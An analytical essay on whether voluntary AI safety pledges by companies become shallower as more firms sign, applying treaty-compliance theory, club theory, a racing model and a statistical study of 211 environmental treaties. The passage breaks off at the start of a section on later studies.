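# Do Voluntary AI Safety Pledges Become Shallower as More Companies Sign Them?

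## The question and how to tell whether a pledge has become shallower

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a public promise that a company makes, usually to a government, and that no law requires it to make or keep. AI companies have promised to test their systems for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, and publish what the systems can and cannot do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives to manage the risks of advanced AI remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law.

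The series began in July 2023, when the White House announced commitments from seven American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their stated purpose, according to the Associated Press in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023), was to ensure that AI products are safe before their public release. Eight more companies joined that September. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments collected promises at a summit in Seoul about frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The UK government announced 16 signatories, some of them from China and the United Arab Emirates. Three more pledges followed in Washington, Paris and London within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026.

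International relations scholars have long suspected that a treaty can attract many members only if it demands little of each. If the same holds for AI companies, a long list of signatories may be a sign that a pledge requires very little of them.

| Pledge | Date | Companies that signed |
|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, first round | 21 July 2023 | 7 |
| White House voluntary commitments, second round | 12 September 2023 | 15 (8 new) |
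| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 21 May 2024 | 16 at launch |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | 6 |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | 9 or 10 |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | No number announced |

Even counting the signatories is harder than it looks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials had added more organisations to the Seoul list by February 2025. For the Paris Call, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names several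 firms that contributed to the principles but does not list signatories.

A count of signatories also doesn't show which companies signed, so participation has to include the share of leading developers that signed as well as the number of signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, pointed out that Google and Meta were not among the ten that signed in Paris. Both are among the six in Washington, so the shorter list may well include more of the leading developers.

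### Depth, and why nobody can read it off the text

The depth of a pledge is the difference between what a signatory does under it and what it would have done without it. A company that already tests every model for its usefulness in biological attacks might sign a promise to run such tests and carry on as before. The pledge then has zero depth for that company, however strict its wording. It is deeper for a company that had no testing and set up a small team because it signed, even if that team does worse work than the first company's.

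Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in 2024 had it not signed in 2023, but one can check whether a practice came before the promise, and it often did. For example, one of the 2023 commitments was to red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find a system's weaknesses. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, noted that many AI companies already did this. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) similarly reported that companies were already taking some of the steps in the new White House accord in some form, or had promised them before.

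Depth is probably low for steps of that kind, but it need not be zero, because a public promise may make a company slower to drop a practice that becomes expensive. This effect would show only in a year when the company wanted to cut back, and until then the pledge would appear to do nothing.

A pledge's depth also changes over time. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The Seoul signatories had promised to be open about their approach to frontier safety, so the pledge may have led to some of these documents. New legal requirements, worried customers or a rival's example could also have led to them. Comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign would help only partly. Companies choose whether to sign, and those that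 can keep the promise most easily have the most reason to do so, so the two groups may have differed before the pledge.

### Stated depth and its five features

Stated depth is how much a company would have to do to comply with a pledge's wording, whether or not any company complies. A reader can judge it from the document alone by looking at five features.

1. How specific the duties are. Almost any spending would satisfy a promise to invest in cybersecurity, which the companies gave in 2023. A promise to hire an external auditor is one that a company has either kept or broken.
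2. Which models the duties cover. A duty to test systems before release, also from 2023, does not reach a model that a company uses only internally, and that may be its most capable one. The shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call extend to training and internal use.
3. Whether an outsider checks. An auditor with real access is worth more than a report that the company writes about itself. An auditor whom the company picks and pays is worth less than one whom a regulator appoints.
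4. Whether there is a deadline. The Washington accord of September 2026 had none at first. In December the White House published dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out: an internal safety team, an external auditor and a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January 2027. The auditors themselves have no date by which to finish.
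5. What follows a breach. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. The new dates did not settle the matter. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, it is unknown whether a company that misses them will face any repercussions.

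These features can change separately, so a single score for stated depth would be misleading. In December the accord gained dates and somewhat more specific duties, and all six companies agreed to them, but the penalty for a breach was as uncertain as before. Qualifying phrases also matter. Developers who signed the Paris Call agreed to support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply without changing anything.

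### Follow-through

Follow-through is what outsiders can show that signatories have done to keep a pledge, and it can fall far short of the pledge's wording. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers made a fairly demanding promise to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024, nearly six months later, that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, the access they had agreed to. Some of the delay may have been practical, since this kind of access takes time to arrange, and the report describes only one point in time.

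High follow-through does not show that a pledge is deep, because a company can fully keep a promise that does not change what it does. Low measured follow-through is also ambiguous, because companies have good reasons to hide how they protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), so an outsider's score may miss work that a company did.

### Three ways a growing pledge can weaken

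Dilution is a weakening of the wording that sponsors accept to gain or keep signatories. Finding it requires comparing two versions of the text and linking the change to recruitment. A vaguer text with a longer list of signatories only suggests dilution, since a change of government could have the same result. Much better evidence would be a draft from which negotiators struck a clause at the request of a company that then signed. In the Paris Call, the wording became slightly stronger as the list grew. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas for immediate results, and names six governments. The Dutch version names nine and adds verification to the areas, although one added word is weak evidence of a trend.

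A composition effect occurs when average follow-through falls because weaker performers join, even though no earlier signatory does less. Detecting it requires scores for each company, grouped by when the company signed. If there is a composition effect, the early group's scores should hold steady and the late group's scores should be lower.

Backsliding means that a signatory does or promises less than it did before. Detecting it requires measuring the same company twice by the same standard. It can happen even when no new companies sign. For example, a company may cut its safety testing because a rival has overtaken it. To show that new signatories caused the backsliding, a study would need to find that the company slipped after others joined, and that comparable companies outside the pledge did not slip at the same time.

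An invented example, with the group sizes of the 2023 White House commitments, shows how easily the three get mixed up. Suppose that the seven original signatories keep 70% of what they promised. Eight more companies join and keep 40%. The average for all fifteen is then

(7 × 70 + 8 × 40) / 15 = 810 / 15 = 54%.

The 16-point drop in average compliance is entirely a composition effect. The average fell because companies with lower compliance signed the pledge, not because any company did less than before.

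If all fifteen companies instead keep 54%, the average is the same, but each of the original seven has slipped by 16 points. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the early signers have backslid.

Diluting the pledge distorts the follow-through rate in the opposite direction. Suppose the pledge contained ten promises and the seven original companies all kept the same seven. If the sponsors delete the three broken promises to make the text more attractive, follow-through rises from 70% to 100% even though no company has changed its conduct. Scores from different years are therefore comparable only if they are measured against the same list of promises.

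Depth can rise even while follow-through falls. If, in the first version, the original seven would have done 65% of the promised things without the pledge and the newcomers only 10%, the pledge accounts for 5 points of the early group's follow-through and 30 points of the newcomers'. When the eight join, average depth rises from 5 points to about 18, while average follow-through falls from 70% to 54%. Whether real newcomers resemble these invented ones is an empirical question, but a fall in average follow-through would be weak grounds for calling a pledge shallower.

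### Why companies sign, and why they might then coast

Reputation is the most obvious reason to sign a promise that no law requires. Rugaber and colleagues report that the White House meeting that produced the 2026 accord was aimed at Americans' fears about AI, and a leading company that stayed away would have had to explain why. Companies may also sign to gain influence, since a company that helps draft a promise has some say over what later becomes the standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected in 2023 that the commitments might shape future rules (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*).

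Companies may also sign a pledge to influence a law they expect or, if they want no law, in the hope that a respectable pledge will make legislation look unnecessary. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a "bridge to government action", and Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap in the absence of a federal law, which President Trump opposes.

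In each case a company gets most of the benefit when it signs, and only later has to commit staff time, pay for audits and delay releases. This tempts companies to free-ride, enjoying the pledge's good name, or the safety that others' efforts bring, without doing their share. If five of six companies commission thorough audits, the sixth can commission a cursory one and still benefit from much of the public reassurance. Where no outsider checks and a breach has no consequence, only embarrassment discourages free-riding, and a company may feel less of it as one of sixteen signatories than as one of six. This argument is based on incentives. Companies do not announce that they signed in order to free-ride, and poor follow-through does not prove that they did, since a smaller company may lack the people to do the work.

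Companies that already do the safety work have the opposite interest. A demanding pledge costs them little and forces their rivals to spend, so they should want specific duties and outside checks. The companies furthest behind should want the credit for signing while committing to as little as possible. Formal models of international cooperation start from much the same conflict, but between countries.

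## What theory predicts about depth and numbers

By the early 1990s a group of political scientists and international lawyers had concluded that governments mostly kept their treaties, even though hardly anyone punished violations. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two of its leading members, blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or sudden economic change, and thought governments needed help and discussion more than penalties. If they were right, a voluntary pledge among AI companies could be both demanding and widely signed.

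Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the record of compliance but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestra rehearsals matter. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by three quarters. She finds equally few in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that orchestras choose their own music, and those with little time to rehearse may have switched to easier pieces.

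### Why a well-kept promise may be an easy one

Set out in steps, the argument of Downs and colleagues runs roughly as follows.

1. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.
2. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that governments promised little more than they would have done anyway.
3. The deeper a treaty is, the more a member can gain by cheating while the others comply, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty itself.
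4. Members will keep a deep treaty only if a cheat expects to lose at least as much from punishment as it gains from cheating.
5. Where punishment is weak, most treaties will therefore be shallow, and governments will break many of the deep ones.

The claim about temptation rests on a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100%. They agree to cut their tariffs by the same amount, and if one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods. Threatening to abandon it for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat to abandon the treaty forever can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. The exact figures depend on the invented payoffs and on an interest rate of 5% per period, but deeper cuts need heavier punishment whenever the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating.

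The historical evidence only partly fits the argument. World trade fits well, since governments made retaliation against rule-breakers nearly automatic when they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s. So does the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement that its sponsors diluted to win unanimous support, removing every meaningful limit on dumping. Pollution then grew. The treaties that cut American and Soviet missiles at the end of the Cold War fit badly, because they were deep and had no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties. The answer is reasonable, but the same reasoning could be used to dismiss almost any counterexample.

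They are more cautious about the number of members than later writers sometimes suggest. They note that a treaty might go deeper if it admitted only governments that would rarely need to cheat, and that this might explain why deep agreements tend to have few members. They answer "We do not know" to the question of whether governments must choose between a strict agreement and a large one.

The tariff model does not fit AI companies neatly. A country punishes a cheat by raising its own tariffs, which hurts the cheat directly. If one company skips its safety tests, a rival can respond by skipping its own, which removes the cheat's head start but puts the public at risk. But companies, unlike countries, are subject to governments that can pass laws, and a believable threat of legislation could deter cheating as retaliation does in the model. If so, a voluntary pledge should be deepest when companies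 think a law is likely, and become shallower as they come to think it less likely, however many companies sign.

### Narrow but deep, or broad but shallow

Countries can avoid a treaty's costs by breaking it or by refusing to join. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, criticized both sides of the compliance debate for ignoring refusals to join or confusing them with breaches. He argues that the worst thing a member can do is behave as if it had never joined. If the other members can credibly threaten a punishment that deters this, they can easily deter smaller breaches with smaller punishments. Compliance then follows, and the hard part is getting countries to join a treaty that is worth joining.

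Large punishments are also hard to believe in, because they usually hurt the countries that carry them out. A threat to end cooperation forever is particularly weak, since all the members would do better to renegotiate once someone had cheated. Barrett finds that full cooperation may be out of reach when three or more countries are involved and can renegotiate. How many countries can manage it depends on the problem. According to an earlier paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), three are too many for some problems, while even 200 count as a small number for others.

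This leaves negotiators with a choice between a treaty that is "narrow but deep" and one that is "broad but shallow". Climate treaties are the usual examples. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), a survey of the economic theory, uses the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 as an example of the narrow kind, with binding cuts for only 37 countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 as an example of the broad kind, with 195 signatories that each set their own target.

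A treaty that everybody signs may still suffer from free-riding, in the less visible form of every member promising too little. Barrett nevertheless thinks a broad treaty is sometimes better than a narrow one, especially where the total cost of the work falls as more countries share it, as it does with cutting carbon emissions. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) shows that countries will often do better by negotiating a treaty that all of them will join, and asking as much as they can without losing anyone.

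Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, also found that modest targets can produce more successful treaties because more countries join. Arithmetic from Harstad's survey shows how. Let *w* be the weight each member gives to the other members' interests when it decides how much to contribute, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own). In suitable units, each of *m* members contributes *w*(*m* − 1), and countries are willing to stay in as long as *m* is at most 1 + 2/*w*.

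If *w* is 1, three countries join and contribute 2 units each, for a total of 6. If *w* is 0.1, a group of any given size contributes a tenth as much, but 21 countries join. Each still contributes 2 units (0.1 × 20), so the modest treaty is as deep per member as the ambitious one, and the total rises to 42.

That result needs 21 countries. If only six exist, each contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units under the modest treaty, for a total of 3, which is half of what three ambitious members achieve. With sixteen countries, the total is 24. The Washington and original Seoul lists had six and sixteen companies, so AI looks more like these cases than like climate, which involves nearly 200 governments. A theorist could reach opposite conclusions about modest pledges depending on whether six or sixteen is closer to the number of companies that matter.

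The countries in Harstad's model also benefit from each other's contributions, which is why they contribute. An AI company benefits from its rivals' caution too, since a disaster at one would damage them all, but it also has products to sell and a reputation to protect. These private motives might make it sign a pledge when a country would stay out, but they might equally make it drop the pledge as soon as a competitor gets ahead.

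### Whether everyone must meet the same standard

Gilligan (2004) argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the idea that a reluctant member weakens everyone else's promise depends on an often unstated assumption that all members must adopt the same policy.

In a model that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom published in 1998, countries that join an agreement set a single pollution limit by majority vote. For example, if eleven countries are ranked by how much pollution each would like to allow, with the cleanest first, and all of them join, the limit will be the one the sixth country prefers. If only the five cleanest join, it will be the third country's choice, which is much stricter. Admitting the dirtier countries loosens the limit for everyone, but only because all members share one limit. Under the model, the two cleanest countries in the small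 group may even pollute more than they did before.

Gilligan replaced the vote with bargaining over a separate limit for each country. In his example, five countries pollute the same water. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. One country proposes a treaty, and the others accept or refuse. If all five join, the proposer emits 0.514, three of the others emit 0.11 each and the fifth emits 1.34, for a total of about 2.18. If the four cleaner countries exclude the fifth, it still emits 2 and the total is about 3.47.

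More surprisingly, the four cleaner countries cut their own emissions further when the dirty one joins the treaty. Together they emit about 0.84 units, compared with 1.47 when the treaty covers only the four of them. The dirty country's cuts benefit the others by more than is needed to make the treaty worth signing, so the proposer can demand stricter limits from them. Relaxing the clean countries' limits would not help win over the dirty one, because it wants permission to pollute and gains nothing if its neighbours pollute too.

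The trade-off should therefore appear where members have to share one policy. Members of a currency union, for example, share one money supply, and European governments argued about whether a "hard core" of countries should go ahead without the rest. Gilligan finds no such argument in the founding of the postwar trade system. Its members set different tariffs, and its sponsors invited governments widely, including very protectionist ones.

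Gilligan's result depends on a rule that he describes as a limitation. If any invited country refuses, no treaty takes effect in that round and bargaining continues. In his example, the dirty country would prefer to stay outside and benefit from the others' cuts, but the rule prevents this. AI pledges have no such rule. The Paris Call, for example, went ahead without Google and Meta.

Gilligan also assumes that a country's cost of cutting pollution does not depend on what other countries do, but an AI company's cost of keeping a safety pledge plainly depends on its rivals. Three months of extra testing would do a company little harm if every rival waited too, but might ruin it if none did. A leading company might therefore refuse to accept a stricter level than its competitors, even if it could meet one, and competition would then bring back the uniform standard that Gilligan treats as optional.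 A lagging company may also dislike separate levels because they make its weaker promise easy to compare with a stricter one, a concern that the dirty country in Gilligan's model does not have.

### Five invented firms

A small example brings these arguments together. Five AI firms, A to E, could each promise some level of safety effort beyond what they would do anyway. Call this level *d*, so that it measures depth. For each unit of depth a firm gains *r* in reputation, with *r* = 1. The effort costs it *c* × *d*²/2, so the early steps are cheap and later ones become expensive, much as publishing a policy is easier than delaying a product. A firm signs as long as the gain covers the cost:

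*r* × *d* ≥ *c* × *d*²/2, which means *d* ≤ 2*r*/*c*.

The firms differ only in *c*, perhaps because the larger ones already have safety teams. If *c* is 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 for firms A to E, the deepest pledges they will sign are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Firms that don't sign make no extra effort.

| Pledge | Firms that sign | Total effort | Effort of the least careful firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level for all: 4 | A | 4 | 0 |
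| Same level for all: 2 | A, B | 4 | 0 |
| Same level for all: 1 | A, B, C | 3 | 0 |
| Same level for all: 0.5 | A, B, C, D | 2 | 0 |
| Same level for all: 0.25 | All five | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Separate levels, each firm at its limit | All five | 7.75 | 0.25 |
| Separate levels, each firm picks its own | All five | 3.875 | 0.125 |

With a uniform pledge, total effort falls from 4 to 1.25 as the number of signatories grows from one to five, even though every firm keeps its promise. Gilligan's point is that this trade-off need not arise when pledges can differ. If each firm accepts the deepest level it can bear, all five sign and the total is 7.75, nearly twice the best uniform result.

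But a firm at its limit gains nothing from signing, so it will go that far only if someone else sets the terms. In Gilligan's model, the country that proposes the treaty does this by offering the others terms they will only just accept. A firm that is free to choose will stop where its own net gain is largest, at *r*/*c*, which is half its limit. The total is then 3.875, slightly less than firm A alone would deliver under the strictest uniform pledge. Separate levels can therefore remove the trade-off and still deliver less than a uniform pledge if firms set their own. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies set their own risk thresholds. A phrase such as "as appropriate" can give companies much the same freedom in a pledge that looks uniform.

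All of this assumes that safety is the sum of everyone's efforts. It might instead depend on the least careful firm, if a single stolen or carelessly released model could cause the disaster all five are trying to prevent. Four of the uniform pledges would then achieve nothing, because at least one firm stays outside and makes no extra effort. The pledge that all five sign would achieve 0.25, making it the best uniform pledge, although it had the lowest total of any pledge in the table. Setting separate levels at the firms' limits would also achieve 0.25 but take far more effort, since anything the other four do beyond 0.25 adds no safety. If the firms picked their own levels, the result would be half as good.

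Which view is more accurate depends on the danger. Research on how to test models adds up across companies, and one careless firm does not cancel it. Protection against the theft of dangerous models probably depends more on the least secure firm, although a weak firm matters less if its models are well behind the frontier. On the weakest-link view, a pledge is also worth very little if the least careful developer would refuse to sign any version of it.

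### When signatories share a good name

In the example, each firm's reputation grew with its own effort. In practice, customers and politicians may know little more than which firms have signed. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) built a theory of voluntary programmes as clubs whose members share a reputation. They studied ISO 14001, an international standard for how a firm manages its effects on the environment.

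A club in this sense provides a benefit, here a good reputation, that many members can enjoy at once and that it can deny to outsiders. A factory could cut its waste without joining, but it would have to convince the public of this by itself, whereas as a member it shares a reputation that others helped to build. This explains why a company might sign a pledge to do what it already does, as many of the 2023 White House signatories did with their testing.

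The same sharing invites free-riding, and once outsiders notice a member that does nothing, the careful members suffer too. A club can protect itself with entry rules that keep out firms unlikely to meet the standard, and by monitoring members and threatening to expel them. Each of these makes membership more demanding and so tends to reduce the number of members. The good a club does depends on both attracting members and upholding standards, and Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, a study of programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, describe a tension between the two in all clubs.

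If the public sees only whether a firm has signed, and a signature is worth 1 to the firm however deep the pledge is, the five firms will sign uniform pledges of up to 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71 and 0.5. Pledges set at these levels keep one, two, three, four and five firms and produce total efforts of about 2, 2.8, 3, 2.8 and 2.5, so the middle pledge, with three members, produces the most effort. These totals depend on monitoring. A firm that can set its own level, or sign and ignore the text, will choose zero because it collects the whole reward anyway.

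How much monitoring a club needs also depends on the law around it. Tremblay-Boire, Prakash and Gugerty argue in *Regulation by Reputation*, a study of non-profit self-regulation, that if clubs fill gaps in governance, the strictness of their monitoring and sanctions will depend on what public law already provides. By this reasoning, an American AI pledge should have strict monitoring because no federal law backs it, and auditors hired by the companies protect the club only partly.

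The theory fits ordinary manufacturers better than it fits the leading AI developers. Few customers have an opinion about a particular factory, so they learn something from a certificate. OpenAI and Google are so well known that their reputations probably depend more on their own conduct than on any list of signatories, and a bad performer may damage its fellow signatories less than the theory suggests. Smaller developers have more to gain from appearing beside them, so they should be the most tempted to sign and then make little effort. Reputations also suffer only from conduct that people find out about, so a company that secretly weakens its safeguards may face no consequences until something goes wrong.

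### A race with an agreement that rivals can punish

Only one of these models is about AI. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize, such as control of a market, which goes to whoever finishes first. At each step, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. A developer that skips precautions at every step has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

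If the disaster risk *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers come to act safely on their own. If it is below 1 − 1/*s*, skipping precautions benefits each developer individually and the two together. Individual and shared interests conflict only between these values, where both developers would be better off acting safely but each has an incentive to skip precautions. If a careless developer moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one (*s* = 1.5), this range runs from a disaster risk of about 33% to about 78%.

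Before the race, the two may agree to be safe. The agreement holds only if both accept, and a developer that accepts it and then cheats can be slowed down, either by the other developer, which slows itself a little in the process, or by an outside body such as a regulator. Developers who openly refuse the agreement face no punishment. This yields five strategies:

- accept the agreement, keep it, and never punish a cheat;
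- accept it, keep it, and punish a cheat;
- accept it and cheat;
- refuse it but act safely anyway;
- refuse it and skip precautions.

Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing well, with an occasional random change of strategy. At low risk, most end up refusing the agreement and racing. In the lower part of the conflict zone, those who keep the agreement and punish cheats take over, and at high risk developers act safely without any agreement. Han and colleagues also test punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not they signed. If this punishment is strong and barely reduces the punisher's own payoff, it suppresses risk-taking at low risk, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. If it is weak, much unsafe behaviour remains in the conflict zone. The voluntary agreement does better in both situations.

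The result is partly due to how signatories treat developers that refuse to sign. A developer that would have been safe under an agreement skips precautions when its opponent will not sign, so refusing does not give the opponent an easy win over a slower, more careful rival. The authors report similar safety outcomes in a variant in which such developers stay safe regardless. Punishment matters more, because developers that signed and then cheated began to appear when it was inefficient. A promise that is merely "morally binding" gives them little to fear.

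In the model, a signatory can slow down a rival that cheats, but it is not obvious how one AI company could do this to another. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation or writing the promise into a legal contract. A contract might work, but it would not be the kind of pledge AI companies have been signing since 2023.

The model also assumes that a disaster wipes out only the careless developer's winnings and harms nobody else. This is why taking a 30% risk of disaster can count as socially preferred. The pledges exist largely because of harm to people outside the race, for example from an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid. If the model included this harm, safety would be socially preferable at much lower risks too, while the developers' private incentives would stay the same. The conflict zone would be wider, and agreements would have to hold where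 developers have even more reason to refuse them.

The agreement in the model also has exactly two parties, and a developer is either safe or not. Han and colleagues expect the race to work in much the same way with more players, and leave agreements among many for future work. Their results support the view of Downs and colleagues that a demanding promise needs some punishment behind it. However, they cannot show whether a pledge becomes shallower as more companies sign it, because neither the depth of the promise nor the number of signatories can vary in the model.

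## Evidence from treaties and from other industries

Theorists disagree about whether a demanding agreement must lose members, and there are too few AI pledges to settle the question statistically. Governments, however, have concluded more than 3,000 environmental agreements, according to *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of the statistical research on why countries join them. Companies in much older industries than AI have also signed voluntary codes, and in some of these industries governments collect data on what the signatories did next.

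### A count of 211 treaties

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) counted how many countries had, by 2006, ratified each of 211 environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join. A country ratifies a treaty, usually by a vote in parliament, to bind itself to what its government has signed. The number of ratifications ranged from 1 to 180.

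They doubted that depth is a single quantity that negotiators turn up or down. Instead they read each treaty and recorded, yes or no, whether it had certain features. They expected three of these to put countries off:

- specific obligations, meaning a numerical target such as the emission cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, because a target makes both the cost and any breach easy to see;
- monitoring, because it makes it harder for a government to interpret the rules in its own favour;
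- enforcement, for much the same reason.

They expected three other features to attract countries. Dispute settlement procedures help separate breaches from misunderstandings. Financial or technical assistance makes it easier to comply, and a secretariat gives small countries information and advice that they could not easily produce themselves.

Their statistical method, negative binomial regression, suits counts that vary more widely than chance alone would produce. It treats the expected number of ratifications as

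years open × e^(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …),

where each *x* is 1 if the treaty has a feature and 0 if it does not. Having a feature therefore multiplies the expected number by e^*b*. For specific obligations *b* is −0.356, and e^−0.356 is about 0.70, so a treaty with numerical targets has roughly 30% fewer ratifications than a similar treaty without them. The calculation also allows for the treaty's subject, such as pollution or wildlife, and for whether it protects something that countries share.

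| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific obligations | −30% | Yes (5% level) |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes (5% level) |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes (1% level) |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes (1% level) |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes (5% level) |
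| Use of an existing secretariat | −16% | No |

Of the three expected deterrents, only specific obligations had an effect that was significant at the 5% level, meaning that a result at least as large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the feature made no difference. Assistance and dispute settlement attracted members as predicted, but treaties with their own secretariats had fewer members. Bernauer and colleagues suggest that treaties with secretariats may also be more ambitious, which would support the trade-off they were questioning. The secretariat result was no longer significant when they excluded protocols, leaving 143 stand-alone treaties.

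They concluded that "policymakers do not necessarily need to water down global treaties" to gain members. By their figures, a treaty with numerical targets and assistance for all members can be expected to get 0.70 × 1.80 = 1.26 times as many ratifications as a treaty with neither, so negotiators who want targets may be able to make up for the lost ratifications by offering assistance. A treaty with targets and a dispute procedure can be expected to get 0.70 × 1.29 = 0.90 times as many as a treaty with neither.

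Setting a target may also be worthwhile even if it loses 30% of the members. The smaller group achieves more in total if the target makes each remaining member do over 43% more than it would have under the vaguer treaty (1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43). Bernauer and colleagues did not measure what members did after ratifying, so their data cannot show how often this happens.

### What the count leaves out

The findings on monitoring and enforcement matter most for AI pledges, where outside checks and penalties are the usual points of dispute. These findings are less certain than the table makes them look. The standard errors imply that a monitoring clause could plausibly do anything from reducing a treaty's ratifications by 22% to increasing them by 43%, and the range for enforcement is almost the same. Bernauer and colleagues did not detect a deterrent effect, but they could have missed a fairly large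 one. For specific obligations, the plausible reduction is between about 4% and 49%.

Yes-or-no coding also hides how strict a clause is. A treaty that requires a 1% cut in pollution counts the same as one that requires 50%, and a clause that provides for inspections counts the same as one that requires only an annual letter. Bernauer and colleagues had tried finer scales, but many categories ended up nearly empty and the coding became less reliable. They accept that most monitoring and enforcement clauses in the treaties they studied may be little more than nominal. Countries have no reason to avoid a treaty over nominal clauses, so the result may mean only that weak monitoring and enforcement don't discourage countries from joining.

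They also looked for a combined effect, reasoning that monitoring should deter ratification more when there is a target to monitor. They compared the ratifications their model predicted for well-known treaties. It predicted 118 for the 1992 climate convention, which has no numerical targets, and 64 for the Kyoto Protocol, which has targets and enforcement (the actual totals were 170 and 109). Most of the predicted gap comes from time, since countries had had fourteen years to ratify the convention and eight to ratify the protocol. The comparison couldn't reveal a combined effect anyway, because the formula multiplies the separate effects together and so assumes that a monitoring clause has the same proportional effect with or without a target.

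Finally, the dataset gives every country equal weight. The United States signed Kyoto in 1998 but never ratified it, and this counts as only one missing ratification out of more than a hundred. A simple count of AI signatories has the same weakness because it gives every company equal weight.

### Treaties written for the members they expect

Delegates usually have a good idea of which countries are likely to join a treaty while they are still writing it, and they adjust the text accordingly. This makes it hard to learn from finished treaties how a stricter text would have affected which countries joined.

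Suppose that delegates are negotiating two treaties, one on an easy problem and one on a hard problem. On the easy problem, 120 countries would ratify a treaty without targets and 100 would ratify one with them. On the hard problem, 80 would ratify a treaty without targets and 20 would ratify one with them. The delegates can accept losing 20 members but not 60, so they put targets only in the easy treaty. Targets would reduce membership in both treaties, and by more in the hard one. But a researcher who compares the two would find 100 members in the treaty with targets and 80 in the treaty without, and might well conclude that targets attract countries.

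Bernauer and colleagues offer two replies. First, they argue that if negotiators fitted every treaty to its likely members, nearly all treaties would have similar numbers of members, whereas membership varies enormously. This rules out perfect foresight, but negotiators who could roughly predict membership would still distort the comparison. Second, they reasoned that powerful countries get the texts they want, so they repeated the analysis for groups of countries divided by income, population and type of government. The main results held in each group. That is reassuring about the influence of powerful countries, but the test would not reveal whether a problem was so hard that it deterred rich and poor countries alike.

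To remove the distortion properly, they would need something that changed each feature of a treaty without otherwise affecting how many countries wanted to join. They say this is impossible to find for all eight features. They concede that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter countries from joining. Negotiations that collapsed left no treaty to count, so the trade-off may occur mostly before there is a text to ratify.

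The same difficulty is likely to be worse for AI pledges, because some of the companies a sponsor hopes to recruit also help draft the pledges. A strict clause in a finished pledge may be one that the expected signatories already found easy to accept.

### Whether later studies agree

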